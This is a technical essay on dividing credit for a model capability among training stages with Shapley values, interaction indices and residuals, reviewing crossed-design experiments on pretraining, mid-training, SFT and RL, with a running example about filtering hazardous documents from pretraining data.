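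One reason to restrict the orders is that some players have prerequisites, so some combinations of players cannot exist. Faigle and Kern introduced a Shapley value for this case in 1992, and Algaba and colleagues restate it. A coalition is feasible only if it contains the prerequisites of all its members, and an order is admissible only if every player joins after its prerequisites. The value averages a player's contributions over the admissible orders. If the stages form a single chain, only one order is admissible, and the value reduces to the checkpoint differences.

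This value satisfies an axiom called hierarchical strength instead of symmetry. It divides each coalition's dividend among its members in proportion to how often each joins last in the admissible orders. *A precedence constraint value revisited* (2016) shows that, for one class of hierarchies, the result equals a weighted Shapley value, which splits joint gains by unequal weights, so imposing an order can amount to choosing an unequal split.

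The split can be extreme. Algaba and colleagues give the example of a factory where labourers make a good and managers then sell it. The good earns nothing until someone sells it, so with one admissible order the managers get all the credit. Similarly, if a base model never completes a hazardous task before RL, pretraining gets zero credit, even if filtering the pretraining data would have prevented the finished model from completing it.

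They also show that a player who contributes nothing can change how others share the credit. Suppose two players earn something only together and can join in either order, so each gets half. Then add a third player who contributes nothing but must join after the first. The first player joins after the second in only one of the three allowed orders, so its share falls to a third. A longer chain of such players behind the first would push its share towards zero. Algaba and colleagues propose a "hierarchical solution" that avoids this by using only the order among the players who produce each joint gain.

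In the running case, though, all the combinations are feasible. The developer can run reasoning training on the filtered base model, so feasibility is no reason to ignore the resulting model's 6% score, which shows how much the finished model depends on the documents.

The order of the stages can vary, as in the K2-Horizon pipeline, which ran RL before SFT. If both orders are possible and give different scores, v(S) no longer has a single value. *The extended Shapley value for generalized cooperative games under precedence constraints* covers games in which a coalition's worth depends on the order in which its members joined.

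### Choosing how much weight each order gets

Another reason to restrict the orders is to reflect what caused what. Frye and colleagues do this with asymmetric Shapley values, which give the orders weights that sum to 1. These values keep efficiency, linearity and the null player axiom but drop symmetry, unless all the weights are equal. With two stages, the only choice is the weight w of the real order, and reasoning gets 4 + 36w points while knowledge gets 44 − 36w.

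| Weight on the real order | Knowledge | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (only the real order) | 8 points (17%) | 40 points (83%) |
| 1/2 (the ordinary Shapley value) | 26 points (54%) | 22 points (46%) |
| 0 (only the reverse order) | 44 points (92%) | 4 points (8%) |

Frye and colleagues developed the method to explain a trained model's predictions, so their players are input features. They object to symmetry because it divides credit equally among features that carry the same information. If one feature completely determines another, an analyst may want to credit only the cause.

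One test used a neural network trained on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Age, sex, native country and race came before the other eight features in the ordering, such as education and marital status, which those four could influence. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, because it helps predict several of the later features. Sex accounted for roughly 3 percentage points of the model's 85% accuracy.

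That argument also applies to stages that duplicate each other. In the earlier example of hazardous documents in both pretraining and mid-training, the ordinary Shapley value gives each stage 22 points. Using only the real order gives pretraining all 44 and mid-training none, which seems right if the model had learned the material before mid-training began.

When stages complement each other, using the real order has the opposite effect, because the joint gain goes to the later stage. Frye and colleagues call their version of this weighting "distal" and say it favours root-cause explanations, but in the invented table it gives 83% of the credit to the most recent cause.

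Knowing the order of the causes does not determine the weights either. Frye and colleagues also define a "proximate" weighting, which uses only the reverse orders, and they use a variant of it in one of their applications. The software package *shapr* (2025) computes asymmetric values from a user-supplied order. People who agree on the order of training stages can still disagree about whether reasoning should get 8%, 46% or 83% of the credit.

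The best argument for using the real order is that it follows the model's history. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) explains that the value of a piece of data changes during training. Text that taught the model a skill early on may be of little use later, and some text helps only when the model already has the skills it builds on. The training path contains information about these changes that the final checkpoint lacks. Checkpoint differences therefore suit a team that wants to know when a capability appeared, perhaps to decide when to run dangerous-capability tests. They would mislead a team deciding whether to filter the documents, because they credit knowledge with only 8 points when filtering would remove 44.

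### What a single share leaves out

Reporting only the shares loses information, even if one accepts the equal split. In each of the three invented tables below, the model scores 2% with neither stage and 50% with both, and the Shapley values are 26 points for knowledge and 22 for reasoning.

| | Knowledge only | Reasoning only | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stages depend on each other | 10% | 6% | +36 |
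| Stages add | 28% | 24% | 0 |
| Stages partly substitute for each other | 46% | 42% | −36 |

Filtering the documents would leave the finished model at 6% in the first case, 24% in the second and 42% in the third. A safety team would probably accept the filter as a safeguard only in the first case, but it cannot tell from the Shapley values which case it is in.

Reporting the interaction solves this for two stages, because readers can then rebuild the whole table from the score with neither stage, the two Shapley values and the interaction. For example, the score with knowledge only is 2 + 26 − 36/2 = 10.

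With more stages, the interaction between two of them can depend on which others are present. In the three-stage example, knowledge and reasoning interact by 36 points without mid-training and by 74 − 18 − 12 + 4 = 48 points with it. An interaction index averages these figures, which gives 42 here. Grabisch and Roubens gave such indices an axiomatic basis in 1999. Their Banzhaf version gives every set of other stages equal weight, while their Shapley version uses weights based on orderings of the stages. The two versions agree when there are three stages. An average can hide large differences, so a team with few stages should also report the separate figures.

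*Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (Heidari, Arefin and colleagues, 2026) measures how much predictive information Shapley values discard. The players are groups of training data, and a datamodel is a formula that predicts the result of training on any subset of the groups. For a reasoning task with eight groups, the researchers fitted a flexible datamodel to some of the subsets. Its predictions for other subsets, each with four groups, had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the measured results. Predictions made by adding up the Shapley values from the same datamodel had a correlation of 0.39.

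### Shapley residuals

*Shapley Residuals* (Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2021) criticizes the use of Shapley values as explanations because of this loss. It compares x₁ + x₂ + x₃ with x₁ + 2x₂x₃ when all three inputs equal 1. If the inputs are independent and average zero, every input has a Shapley value of 1 in both functions. But in the second function, a small increase in x₂ changes the output twice as much as the same increase in x₁.

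A Shapley value can also be close to zero for an input that matters a lot. Kumar and colleagues trained a decision tree to predict office occupancy from the light level and the hour. For one example, knowing the light level raised the predicted probability by 0.16 when the hour was unknown and lowered it by 0.24 when the hour was known. The Shapley value is the average of these two effects, −0.04. A training stage that helped one base model and harmed another could get a similarly small share.

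They remedy this by calculating a residual for each player. The four models in the invented table can be drawn as the corners of a square, where each edge is a change to one stage. The two edges that add knowledge have values of 8 and 44, which would be equal if the effects were additive. For knowledge, the method uses least squares to fit a new table of scores whose changes are as close as possible to 8 and 44 on the knowledge edges and to zero on the reasoning edges. The gain in the fitted table from neither stage to both is 26 points, which is the Shapley value of knowledge. The residual is the difference between these target changes and the fitted ones, which here is 9 points on each of the four edges, a quarter of the interaction.

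Kumar and colleagues then divide the residual's length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) by the length of the original changes. For knowledge, this ratio is 18 / 44.7, or 0.40. For reasoning, it is 0.45. A ratio of zero would mean that the stage does not interact with any other. With two stages, the ratio is another way to express their interaction. With more stages, the residual includes all of a stage's interactions, even those that involve three or more stages.

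Defenders of the Shapley value can reply that it is a rule for dividing a total and does so exactly as its axioms require. Two shares cannot carry all the information in four scores, and neither can the output of any other rule that gives one number per stage. Kumar and colleagues want residuals attached to Shapley values as a warning, not used as a rival measure of importance, so the values can still be used to divide a payment.

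*Compositional RL* describes the Shapley value as a player's expected usefulness over all the coalitions it might end up in. For two stages, 26 points is the expected effect of the hazardous documents if half of developers also use reasoning training. Someone deciding whether to publish a dataset might want such an estimate, but should base it on a realistic probability of reasoning training. If that probability is p, the expected effect is 8 + 36p points, or about 40 points when nine in ten developers use reasoning training. A team with one particular pipeline already knows which stages it has, so it doesn't need to average over the possibilities.

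Other researchers treat interactions as findings in their own right. Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues (2024), in *Knowing Your Nonlinearities*, measured interactions between input words in language models and found that words in the same idiom often interact more strongly than other pairs. They used a pairwise approximation because exact residuals required too much computation with so many inputs. Kumar and colleagues put the practical limit at 20 to 30 players. With a handful of training stages, most of the computation goes into training the models, and calculating exact residuals and indices afterwards takes almost none.

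### An experiment that trained every subset

Heidari and colleagues also trained models on every possible subset of the players, which were again groups of training data, not stages. The task was modular arithmetic with written-out working. They sorted the training expressions by whether they contained two, three, four or five operators, and split each set into two random halves, which made eight groups. They trained on all 2⁸ = 256 subsets with three random seeds, for 768 runs, and tested the models every two epochs (passes through the training data) on 500 unseen expressions of each length. They could then calculate Shapley values and Banzhaf interaction indices directly from measured scores.

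On five-operator problems, the contributions of the three- and four-operator data rose early and then levelled off or declined. The five-operator data later became the largest contributor. Dividing the credit halfway through training could therefore have produced a different ranking of the groups than dividing it at the end.

Some of the interactions also changed sign. Around the time the models were learning the task, the two halves of the five-operator data were worth more together than the sum of their separate contributions. By the final checkpoint they were redundant, with an interaction index of about −0.20 (range −0.22 to −0.17 across the three seeds). One explanation is that the models needed all the examples they could get at first, but either half was nearly enough after longer training. The share of variation between subsets that no additive formula could explain peaked at about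 66% and ended at about 22%.

The groups belong to one training set, so the experiment does not show how credit divides between successive stages. But it suggests that an interaction may depend on how long training runs, so the interaction may change if a developer doubles the length of a stage.

### The number of models needed

A search of preprints from 2025 onward found no Shapley division of a capability over training stages. The nearest work divides credit among data. *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025) describes methods whose players are single training examples or whole data sources. If each source supplied exactly one stage, dividing credit among sources would be much the same as dividing it among stages.

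The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) discusses Shapley values for single training examples. Its discussion of training stages cites studies such as LIMA, which fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on only 1,000 selected examples. The model performed close to GPT-4 in a controlled human study. LIMA interprets this result as support for the hypothesis that a model's knowledge comes mainly from pretraining.

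The computation required is an obvious obstacle. A full crossed design needs 2ⁿ finished models, or 32 for five stages, before any repeats with different seeds. *SurrogateSHAP* (2026), which divides credit among contributors of training images, notes that every subset needs its own training run and a set of generated samples to score. It proposes a proxy that avoids the retraining.

Datamodels also reduce the number of runs. Heidari and colleagues trained on 1,024 of the roughly 16.8 million possible subsets of 24 data groups, then fitted a formula that predicts the score from the groups included. Its squared error on unseen subsets was 7% of the variance in the scores, compared with 67% for an additive formula, which ignores interactions. They had designed the task to contain strong interactions. A pipeline with three stages has too few combinations for this method to save many runs. A later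 section covers estimates from a single training run.

Pipelines can share their early stages, so training 2ⁿ pipelines takes less than 2ⁿ times the compute of training one. A three-stage design with two trained versions of each stage needs two runs of the first stage, four of the second and eight of the third. At the speeds Ettinger and colleagues reported for their 32-billion-parameter model, two base models would take about 94 days on their cluster, and post-training both would take another 18. The versions without post-training need no extra runs. The total is 112 days instead of the usual 56, and repeating everything with three seeds would take 336.

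The team needs the repeated runs mainly to measure the interaction. Suppose each cell of a two-stage table has one independent run, and scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of s. A Shapley value is calculated by adding and subtracting the four scores and halving the result, so its standard deviation is s. The interaction is calculated from the same four scores without halving, so its standard deviation is 2s. In Zhou's three RL runs, which varied only the RL stage, s was about 0.9 points, which would put the interaction's standard deviation at about 1.7 points. Measuring the interaction as precisely as the Shapley values takes four times as many runs per cell.

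## Small models trained from scratch with every stage under control

Pretraining a tiny model takes so little compute that researchers can repeat it. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained models with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens each. One run takes about 6 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations, by the usual estimate of six per parameter per token. Pretraining the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model took well over 100,000 times as many. Zhang, Neubig and Yue could therefore pretrain again on different data and rerun the later stages. They also generated all the data themselves, so they knew exactly what each model had seen before RL began.

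### Arithmetic problems with checkable steps

To write each problem, a program first drew a graph in which each node is a quantity, such as the number of lions in a zoo, and each arrow shows that one quantity depends on another. It then chose the numbers and turned the graph into a word problem about zoo animals, schools or a film festival. A problem's difficulty is the number of arithmetic operations in its graph, from 2 to 20. The text omits some relations, so a model may have to infer that the total number of animals is the lions plus the elephants. One sample problem, about schools in three towns, reduces to the equation 2x + 18 = 22.

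Because the researchers have the graph, they can check the reasoning as well as the answer. Their grader compares each step's value, and the quantities used to compute it, with the graph. A solution counts as correct only if every required step and the final number match, so a lucky guess gets no credit. Such checking is rarely possible outside artificial tasks. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), another controlled study, notes that it is usually impossible to list all the valid steps for a problem in natural language, which makes faulty reasoning behind a right answer hard to detect.

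The pretraining text consisted of problems with worked solutions, so the models could already answer questions when pretraining ended. The researchers skipped SFT and applied RL with GRPO.

### Different RL data on one base model

In the first experiment, pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. Within 128 attempts, the base model could solve nearly all of these, some problems with 11 to 14 operations, and almost none with 15 to 20. The researchers then ran RL on about 200,000 problems, in four versions that differed only in difficulty. One version used problems within the pretraining range, and the others used problems around its upper limit (9 to 12 operations), just beyond it (11 to 14) and far beyond it (17 to 20).

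On problems with 2 to 10 operations, every version of RL raised pass@1 but none raised pass@128. On harder problems, RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations consistently raised pass@128, even for problems with 15 to 20 operations, which appeared in neither pretraining nor RL. The largest gain was 42 points. When the RL problems were within the pretraining range or far beyond it, the reward hardly improved during training.

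The lack of improvement on the easy problems is weaker evidence than it looks, because the base model's pass@128 on them was already close to 100% and RL had almost no room to raise it.

The same RL run seems only to sharpen existing abilities on one set of test problems but to extend them on another, so a single figure for its contribution would depend on the mix of problems in the test. Because pretraining was the same throughout, this experiment can't show whether RL's effect depends on pretraining.

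### One RL recipe on different pretraining data

To test that, the researchers fixed the RL problems at 11 to 14 operations and varied the share of pretraining problems near the top of the pretraining difficulty range, from almost none to half. A larger share raised pass@128 on problems with 15 to 20 operations, both before and after RL. RL added the most, over 22 points, when the share was 20%, and much less when it was larger.

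The sign of the interaction depends on the reference version. Raising the share of hard problems in the pretraining data from almost none to 20% makes RL more effective, but raising it from 20% to half makes RL less effective. A developer who improved the pretraining data in this second range would get a better final model but measure a smaller effect of RL, even with the same RL recipe.

Another experiment is closer to the running case, because it concerns a topic that pretraining may have left out. Every model's pretraining data included zoo problems of every difficulty. School problems with only two operations made up 0%, 0.1%, 1% or 10% of the data. RL then used equal numbers of zoo and school problems, with 2 to 20 operations.

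With 0% or 0.1% exposure to school problems in pretraining, the reward did not improve during RL and the models failed to transfer their reasoning to those problems. With 1% exposure, RL succeeded even on school problems with 20 operations, and the gain in pass@128 reached 60 points. The RL recipe was the same each time, so its effect depends on the base model, and an effect measured on one base model can't be assumed to hold for another.

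The researchers also varied the other stage. They kept pretraining at 1% school problems and changed the share of school problems in RL. With 0% or 1%, the model made little progress on schools. With about 10%, its pass@128 on school problems rose by over 76 points, and larger shares added little more. The two experiments together fill three cells of a crossed design:

| School problems in pretraining | RL with 0–1% school problems | RL with half school problems |
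|---|---|---|
| 0–0.1% | Not trained | Fails on schools |
| 1% | Little progress on schools | Succeeds |

The missing model would have seen almost no school problems in either stage, so it would presumably fail too. If it did fail, nearly all of the gain would come from the interaction between the stages. Each stage's removal share would be close to 100% and its addition share close to zero, as in the invented case where a score needs every stage.

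The 1% threshold can change with the content of the pretraining data. In another experiment, school problems again made up only 0.1% of that data but covered every difficulty. This time the model substantially transferred its reasoning to school problems, even when RL contained none. The content of the pretraining text on a topic can evidently matter as much as the amount. A developer who removes 99.9% of the documents on a hazardous topic would therefore want to know whether the rest contain isolated facts or complete worked procedures.

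### Splitting a budget between mid-training and RL

Zhang, Neubig and Yue also asked how to divide a fixed amount of computation between mid-training and RL. Both stages used the same data, mostly problems with 11 to 14 operations, but mid-training taught the model to predict the next token of worked solutions, while RL rewarded the model's own attempts.

To compare the compute used by RL and mid-training, the researchers converted RL into an equivalent number of mid-training tokens. Training on a token takes about 6P operations in a model with P parameters (2P to compute the prediction and 4P to work out the update). RL uses the same 6P, plus 2P to generate the token and 2P to run a reference copy of the model, for a total of 10P. Each RL token therefore takes as much compute as 5/3 of a mid-training token. With six attempts per problem and 2,048 tokens per attempt, 51,200 RL problems take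 about as much compute as 1.05 billion tokens of mid-training.

For problems with 11 to 14 operations, pass@1 was highest when 20% of the budget went to RL, compared with 80% for problems with 15 to 20. The main finding is that mid-training followed by RL beats RL alone, by 10.8% on the hardest problems, but this depends on the metric and the budget. With budgets of 8.4 billion tokens or more, RL alone had the best pass@128 on the hardest problems, though including some mid-training still gave the best pass@1.

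These comparisons show which split is best but don't isolate the effect of either stage. Moving from 100% RL to 80% RL adds mid-training and removes RL, so the change in score combines two effects. Separating them would require models with the same amount of RL but different amounts of mid-training, and therefore different total compute.

The reward also affects what RL contributes. Rewarding correct steps as well as correct final answers raised pass@1 by 4 to 5 points on problems with 15 to 20 operations.

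### Does RL add new capability?

These experiments bear on a dispute over whether RL gives a model new abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. Yang Yue (not the Xiang Yue of the arithmetic study) and colleagues argue that current RL does not create new reasoning. Besides the pass@k results described earlier, they found that the solutions their RL-trained models wrote were already among those the base models would produce. On Minerva, a mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model beat its RL-trained version by about 9 points with 128 attempts. They found that distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's solutions, did extend what the model could solve, unlike RL.

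Another argument on this side is theoretical, and *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* attributes it to Wu and colleagues. If RL learns only from a model's own attempts, it cannot reinforce an answer that has zero probability. On the other side, Zhang, Neubig and Yue cite Yuan and colleagues, whose RL-trained models handled new combinations of functions that the base model could not.

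Zhang, Neubig and Yue think the two sides studied different kinds of task. Pretraining covers standard mathematics and coding heavily, so RL has little to add at large k. The studies that report new skills used artificial tasks that pretraining barely covered, which left RL more room. Both patterns appear in their own models. This explains well why RL's gains differ so much, and it makes the dispute one about how pretraining and RL interact. Qu (2026) argues in *Primitives and Paths* that the answer depends on what the base model can already do.

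The explanation leaves open what counts as a new capability. Suppose the base model solves a hard problem once in 5,000 tries, and RL raises this to once in 100. Pass@128 rises from 2.5% to 72%, which looks like a new capability, although the base model could already produce the solution. A language model gives every possible answer some probability, so a sceptic can always describe a gain as amplification. Yue and colleagues concede that, with enough attempts, even random sampling of tokens would eventually produce a correct solution, so they limit their claim to realistic numbers of attempts. As with elicitation, the label doesn't change how much performance would be lost without RL.

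The effect of RL also depends on which parts of the skill the base model has. Qu tested three small language models on artificial tasks that combine several basic operations. Some checkpoints could carry out every basic operation reliably, yet RL did not improve them, because they never produced a complete solution during training. After a modest amount of supervised training on combinations, RL made large gains. This seems to conflict with Zhang, Neubig and Yue, who advise that basic operations in pretraining are enough for RL to build on. But their models had already learned to combine up to 20 operations in zoo problems, and only the school setting was unfamiliar.

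Evidence from larger, existing models points the same way. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that finds problems a base model can barely solve or can't solve, gives the model a teacher's guidance on them, and then applies RL. The method raised both pass@1 and pass@256 for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. However, the guidance brings in outside knowledge, much as distillation does, so the gain can be attributed to the combination of guidance and RL, and not clearly to RL alone.

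The difference in coverage explains why RL might add nothing at large k, but not why it sometimes lowers pass@k, as it did on Minerva.

### Pretraining mixtures under the same RL

Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, offer a likely reason for the fall. They pretrained models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters on mathematical text, usually mixed with question-and-answer sets in recognisable formats. TinyGSM answers questions with short programs, OpenMathInstruct1 with programs in a different style, and OpenMathInstruct2 with ordinary prose, so the researchers could see which data each output resembled. They then ran RL on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, mostly with the PPO algorithm.

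RL quickly made the models answer in one format. By the end of its first pass through the RL problems, a 150-million-parameter model pretrained on all three sets was writing almost only TinyGSM-style programs. Its accuracy also rose most during that pass. Its pass@64 had fallen slightly by the end of RL. This may be because some problems are easier in one format and some in another, so a model that uses only one loses the benefit of trying several. With a larger penalty for drifting from the base model, some answers were still in prose, pass@1 ended up about the same, and pass@64 did not fall.

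A small change in pretraining could alter which answer format dominated after RL. One model saw OpenMathInstruct1 four times during pretraining, along with TinyGSM. Before RL, 62% of its answers were in the OpenMathInstruct1 style and 28% in the TinyGSM style, but RL shifted it to the TinyGSM style, which was more accurate. Another model saw OpenMathInstruct1 eight times. It started with a similar mix, and its TinyGSM-style answers were also more accurate, but RL shifted it to the OpenMathInstruct1 style. It ended with lower accuracy than the first model and got worse towards the end of training. Comparing the formats of the two base models' answers would therefore have given a developer little warning that the same RL would affect them so differently.

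The gain from RL also grew with the amount of suitable pretraining data. Among 150-million-parameter models that saw TinyGSM one, two, four or eight times, the one that saw it eight times improved the most during RL and had the best final score.

The results for the 1-billion-parameter models on MATH-500, a harder test that was not part of RL training, allow a direct calculation. If the earlier stage is pretraining with or without OpenMathInstruct2, and the later stage is RL or no RL, the four scores are:

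| Question-and-answer data in pretraining | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| TinyGSM only | 4.8% | 9.6% |
| TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct2 | 33.4% | 43.6% |

RL's addition effect is 4.8 points and its removal effect is 10.2, so the interaction is 5.4 points. The Shapley values are 31.3 points for the extra pretraining data and 7.5 for RL. On a logarithmic scale the interaction is negative, because RL doubled the lower score but raised the higher one by less than a third. The 5.4-point estimate is also uncertain. With 500 test problems, its standard error is about 3.5 points if the errors in the four scores are independent, and variation between training runs would add to that. It is much clearer that the extra pretraining data made far more difference than RL did. That data, OpenMathInstruct2, contains problems similar to those in the test.

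### Why the stages interact

Two mathematical models published in 2026 derive this kind of dependence from simple assumptions. Both replace the language model with something small enough to analyse, so they can show how an interaction might arise but not how large it is in practice.

*An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (Patel, Confavreux et al., 2026) treats pretraining as learning which features of the data are useful. A later stage learns to make decisions from those features but cannot change them. Each task is a sequence of T yes-or-no decisions. SFT corrects each decision separately, though some of its labels may be wrong. RL gives a reward only if all T decisions are correct, which happens with probability Pᵀ if each is correct with probability P.

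That exponent makes SFT and RL interact strongly. On a task with 12 decisions, a model that guesses succeeds about once in 4,096 attempts. If SFT raises the accuracy of each decision from 50% to 70%, the model succeeds about once in 72. With six attempts per problem, as in the arithmetic experiments, the share of problems with at least one success rises from about one in 700 to one in 12. RL can then start learning almost at once instead of spending a long time with practically no reward. Patel and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on GSM8K. Its reward stayed near zero at first without SFT and rose sooner with it.

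In most of the mathematical results, longer SFT also improved the accuracy that RL eventually reached. So SFT could affect the final model even if the developer ran RL until accuracy stopped improving.

In this model, pretraining limits how low the error can get after SFT or RL. The lowest possible error is inversely proportional to the square root of the amount of pretraining data, so four times as much data halves it. The final errors of SFT and RL fell at the same rate. However, freezing the features builds this limit into the model. Real post-training updates all the weights, so the result isn't evidence that RL can never improve what a model learned in pretraining.

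Patel and colleagues also calculated how best to divide computation among pretraining, SFT and RL. Pretraining always got the largest share. RL's best share depended on the quality of the SFT data, and was larger when the labels were noisier. As the total budget increased, RL's best share first rose and then fell.

Javanmard, Mirzasoleiman and Mirrokni (2026), in *Theoretical Perspectives on Data Quality and Synergistic Effects*, reach a similar conclusion using a different method. Their model is a simplified transformer that estimates the weights of a linear equation from examples in its prompt, refining its estimate over k steps before it answers. SFT gives it the correct estimate at every step, while the stage that stands for RL checks only the final estimate.

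The last-step training works better when pretraining data varied more in the direction the new task requires. In one dimension, if that variation was g and the new task adds d, each refinement step multiplies the error by about d/g at the start of post-training. If d is 1 and g is 2, three steps reduce the error to an eighth. If g is 0.1, the error grows by a factor of 10 at each step, or 1,000 after three. Training is then unstable unless the updates are extremely small, which slows progress on everything else. In this model, RL therefore works well on tasks that pretraining partly covered and badly on new ones.

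SFT suffers less from this problem because it corrects each step. In their analysis, it does best with a small set of examples that the pretrained model finds hard, since a larger set can interfere with what the model already learned. Javanmard and colleagues confirmed the difference in a transformer with 9.5 million parameters, where more data eventually made SFT worse but kept improving the training that checks only final answers.

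In the first model, RL fails on unfamiliar tasks because it gets too little reward to learn from, while in the second it fails because the updates are too unstable. The second model omits random attempts and rewards, so it cannot represent a run in which every attempt fails. The flat rewards in the arithmetic experiments fit the first explanation better, since GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails.

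### From arithmetic to hazardous capability

The arithmetic problems state all the numbers in the question, and a model needs almost no outside facts to solve them. Exposure to school problems taught the models the wording of such problems rather than specialist knowledge. In the hazardous case, the model must recall facts that the question leaves out. RL would plausibly be even less effective if the model had never learned those facts, since it is unlikely to guess them while reasoning. An experiment on school vocabulary can't confirm this, and the filtered base models discussed later are better evidence.

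Another reason the 1% figure is hard to transfer is that every pretraining run had 10 billion tokens. The 1% was always 100 million tokens, so the experiment doesn't show whether the share or the amount mattered. In a corpus of 15.1 trillion tokens, like the one behind the largest K2-Horizon model, 1% would be 151 billion tokens, and 100 million tokens would be less than a thousandth of 1%. If a filter removed all but a tiny fraction of the text on a topic, the remainder might be far too little for RL to build on or more than enough, depending on whether the share or the amount matters.

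Model size can also change the result. With the same three question-and-answer sets in pretraining, Zhao and colleagues found that RL moved the 150-million-parameter model towards TinyGSM programs but the 1-billion-parameter model towards prose. Before RL, the larger model had used prose least often and had answered more accurately with TinyGSM programs. Studying only the smaller model would have led to the wrong prediction for the larger one. Even the larger model is tiny by current standards, which is a reason to look for crossed designs at larger scales, such as *Front-Loading Reasoning*, a 2025 study of an 8-billion-parameter model.

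## Retraining larger models with early and late stages crossed

Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (*Front-Loading Reasoning*, 2025) pretrained four 8-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 1 trillion tokens, to find out whether worked reasoning belongs in pretraining or can wait until SFT, where developers usually put it. Each pretraining run used 512 GPUs, so few groups could repeat the experiment.

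### Four base models and three sets of SFT data

The researchers trained the baseline model only on a general corpus of web text, mathematics and code. For each of the other three models, they replaced a fifth of that corpus, about 200 billion tokens, with questions and worked answers. The *diverse* set has 336 billion tokens on many subjects, with answers of uneven quality that average about 550 tokens. The *curated* set has 1.2 million examples from stronger models, with answers that average more than 10,000 tokens. The *combined* set contains both.

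They then fine-tuned the models on 4.8 million samples from one of the three sets. The table gives average scores before and after SFT on the curated set.

| Reasoning data in pretraining | Before SFT, % | After curated SFT, % |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 52.7 | 29.9 |
| Curated | 55.0 | 37.3 |
| Diverse | 64.1 | 46.7 |
| Combined | 64.1 | 51.0 |

The scores are lower after SFT because the researchers switched to harder tests, including AIME (a mathematics competition) and graduate-level science. The difference between the two columns therefore doesn't measure the effect of SFT.

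The baseline pretraining uses 200 billion more tokens of general text, including mathematics and code, in place of the reasoning data. The measured effect of the reasoning data is therefore what it adds beyond the text it replaced. Losing that text seems to have done little harm, since scores on common-sense and reading tests hardly changed.

Akter and colleagues conclude that diversity matters more than quality in pretraining, because the diverse set helped much more than the curated one. Repetition may explain part of this difference. The curated set has roughly 12 billion tokens, at a little over 10,000 per answer, so filling a fifth of the pretraining data would take about 16 passes through it. The diverse set is large enough to supply the same share without repetition.

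### Pretraining data crossed with SFT data

The experiment also varied the SFT data, so it can show whether the effect of that data depends on pretraining. Here the later stage is SFT on the curated set, and its reference version is SFT on the diverse or combined set ("mixed-quality"). The three models pretrained on reasoning data average 45.0% with curated SFT and 31.4% with mixed-quality SFT.

The baseline scores 29.9% with curated SFT, but its score with mixed-quality SFT has to be inferred. Akter and colleagues report an average of 26.62% for the baseline after SFT. For the reasoning-pretrained models, the corresponding figure is the mean over the three SFT sets in every subject. If the baseline figure is also such a mean, the missing score is (3 × 26.62 − 29.92) / 2, or about 25.0%. The paper has no breakdown that confirms this.

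| | Mixed-quality SFT | Curated SFT |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning data in pretraining | 25.0 (inferred) | 29.9 |
| Reasoning data in pretraining (mean of three models) | 31.4 | 45.0 |

The total gain is 20.0 points. The removal effects are 15.1 points for the pretraining data and 13.6 for the SFT data, which add up to 143% of the gain. The addition effects are 6.4 points for pretraining and 4.9 for SFT, which add up to 57%. The interaction is 8.7 points, and the Shapley values are 10.7 for pretraining and 9.3 for SFT.

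The interaction is positive for any inferred score above 16.3%, so its sign doesn't depend on that score being exactly right. It is also positive on a logarithmic scale, because curated SFT data multiplies the score by 1.43 after reasoning-rich pretraining and by 1.20 without it.

By the same inference, the interaction is about 14 points in both mathematics and code but slightly negative in science. In mathematics, including reasoning data in pretraining adds about 1 point when the SFT data is of mixed quality and about 16 when it is curated. A developer who used only the mixed-quality SFT set would have concluded that the pretraining data did almost nothing for mathematics.

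### Effects that appear only after SFT

The diverse and combined models score almost the same before SFT, at 64.09% and 64.07%. After the same curated SFT, the combined model is ahead by 4.25 points. Akter and colleagues call this a latent effect of high-quality pretraining data, because SFT seems to bring out a benefit that did not show in the earlier tests.

The latent effect doesn't come only from the harder tests introduced after SFT, because it also appears on the four tests used both before and after: GSM8K and MATH-500 in mathematics, and MMLU and MMLU-Pro, which cover many academic subjects. On their average, the combined model trails the diverse one by 1.5 points before SFT and leads by 2.4 after it. The harder tests could still have contributed to the pattern if they measure something that the combined model already had. The prompts also changed, since base models need a few worked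 examples.

Most of the reversal comes from MATH-500, where the combined model goes from 8.8 points behind to 3.4 ahead. If the reversal is real, no order-preserving rescaling can remove it. But the researchers trained each base model only once, so we don't know how much two runs on the same data would differ. They averaged several sets of answers from each model, which reduces the noise from sampling answers but not the variation between training runs.

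The curated data that distinguishes the combined model is also the SFT data, so this model saw the same examples in both stages. Its advantage after SFT might therefore come from the quality of those examples or from having already trained on them. Fine-tuning both models on a third set of equally good examples could separate the two explanations.

The model pretrained on curated data alone leads the baseline by 2.3 points before SFT and by 7.4 points after SFT on the same examples. If the second exposure merely duplicated the first, the lead should have shrunk. Akter and colleagues take the wider lead as evidence that the second exposure reinforces the first.

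A safety team that tests only base models could miss a latent effect that matters later. Models trained on two candidate corpora might look equally safe until the developer applies the usual post-training to both.

### Does the advantage grow with each stage?

Akter and colleagues say that the advantage of reasoning-rich pretraining grows at every stage of post-training. They report gaps of about 8 points after pretraining, 9 after SFT and nearly 19 after RL. But the first two gaps are between the baseline and the average of the three other models, while the last is between the baseline and the best of those three, the combined model.

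The four shared tests allow a comparison of the same two models at every stage:

| Average on four shared tests, % | Before SFT | After curated SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 47.1 | 60.7 | 58.4 |
| Combined | 63.4 | 78.2 | 77.5 |
| Difference | 16.3 | 17.5 | 19.1 |

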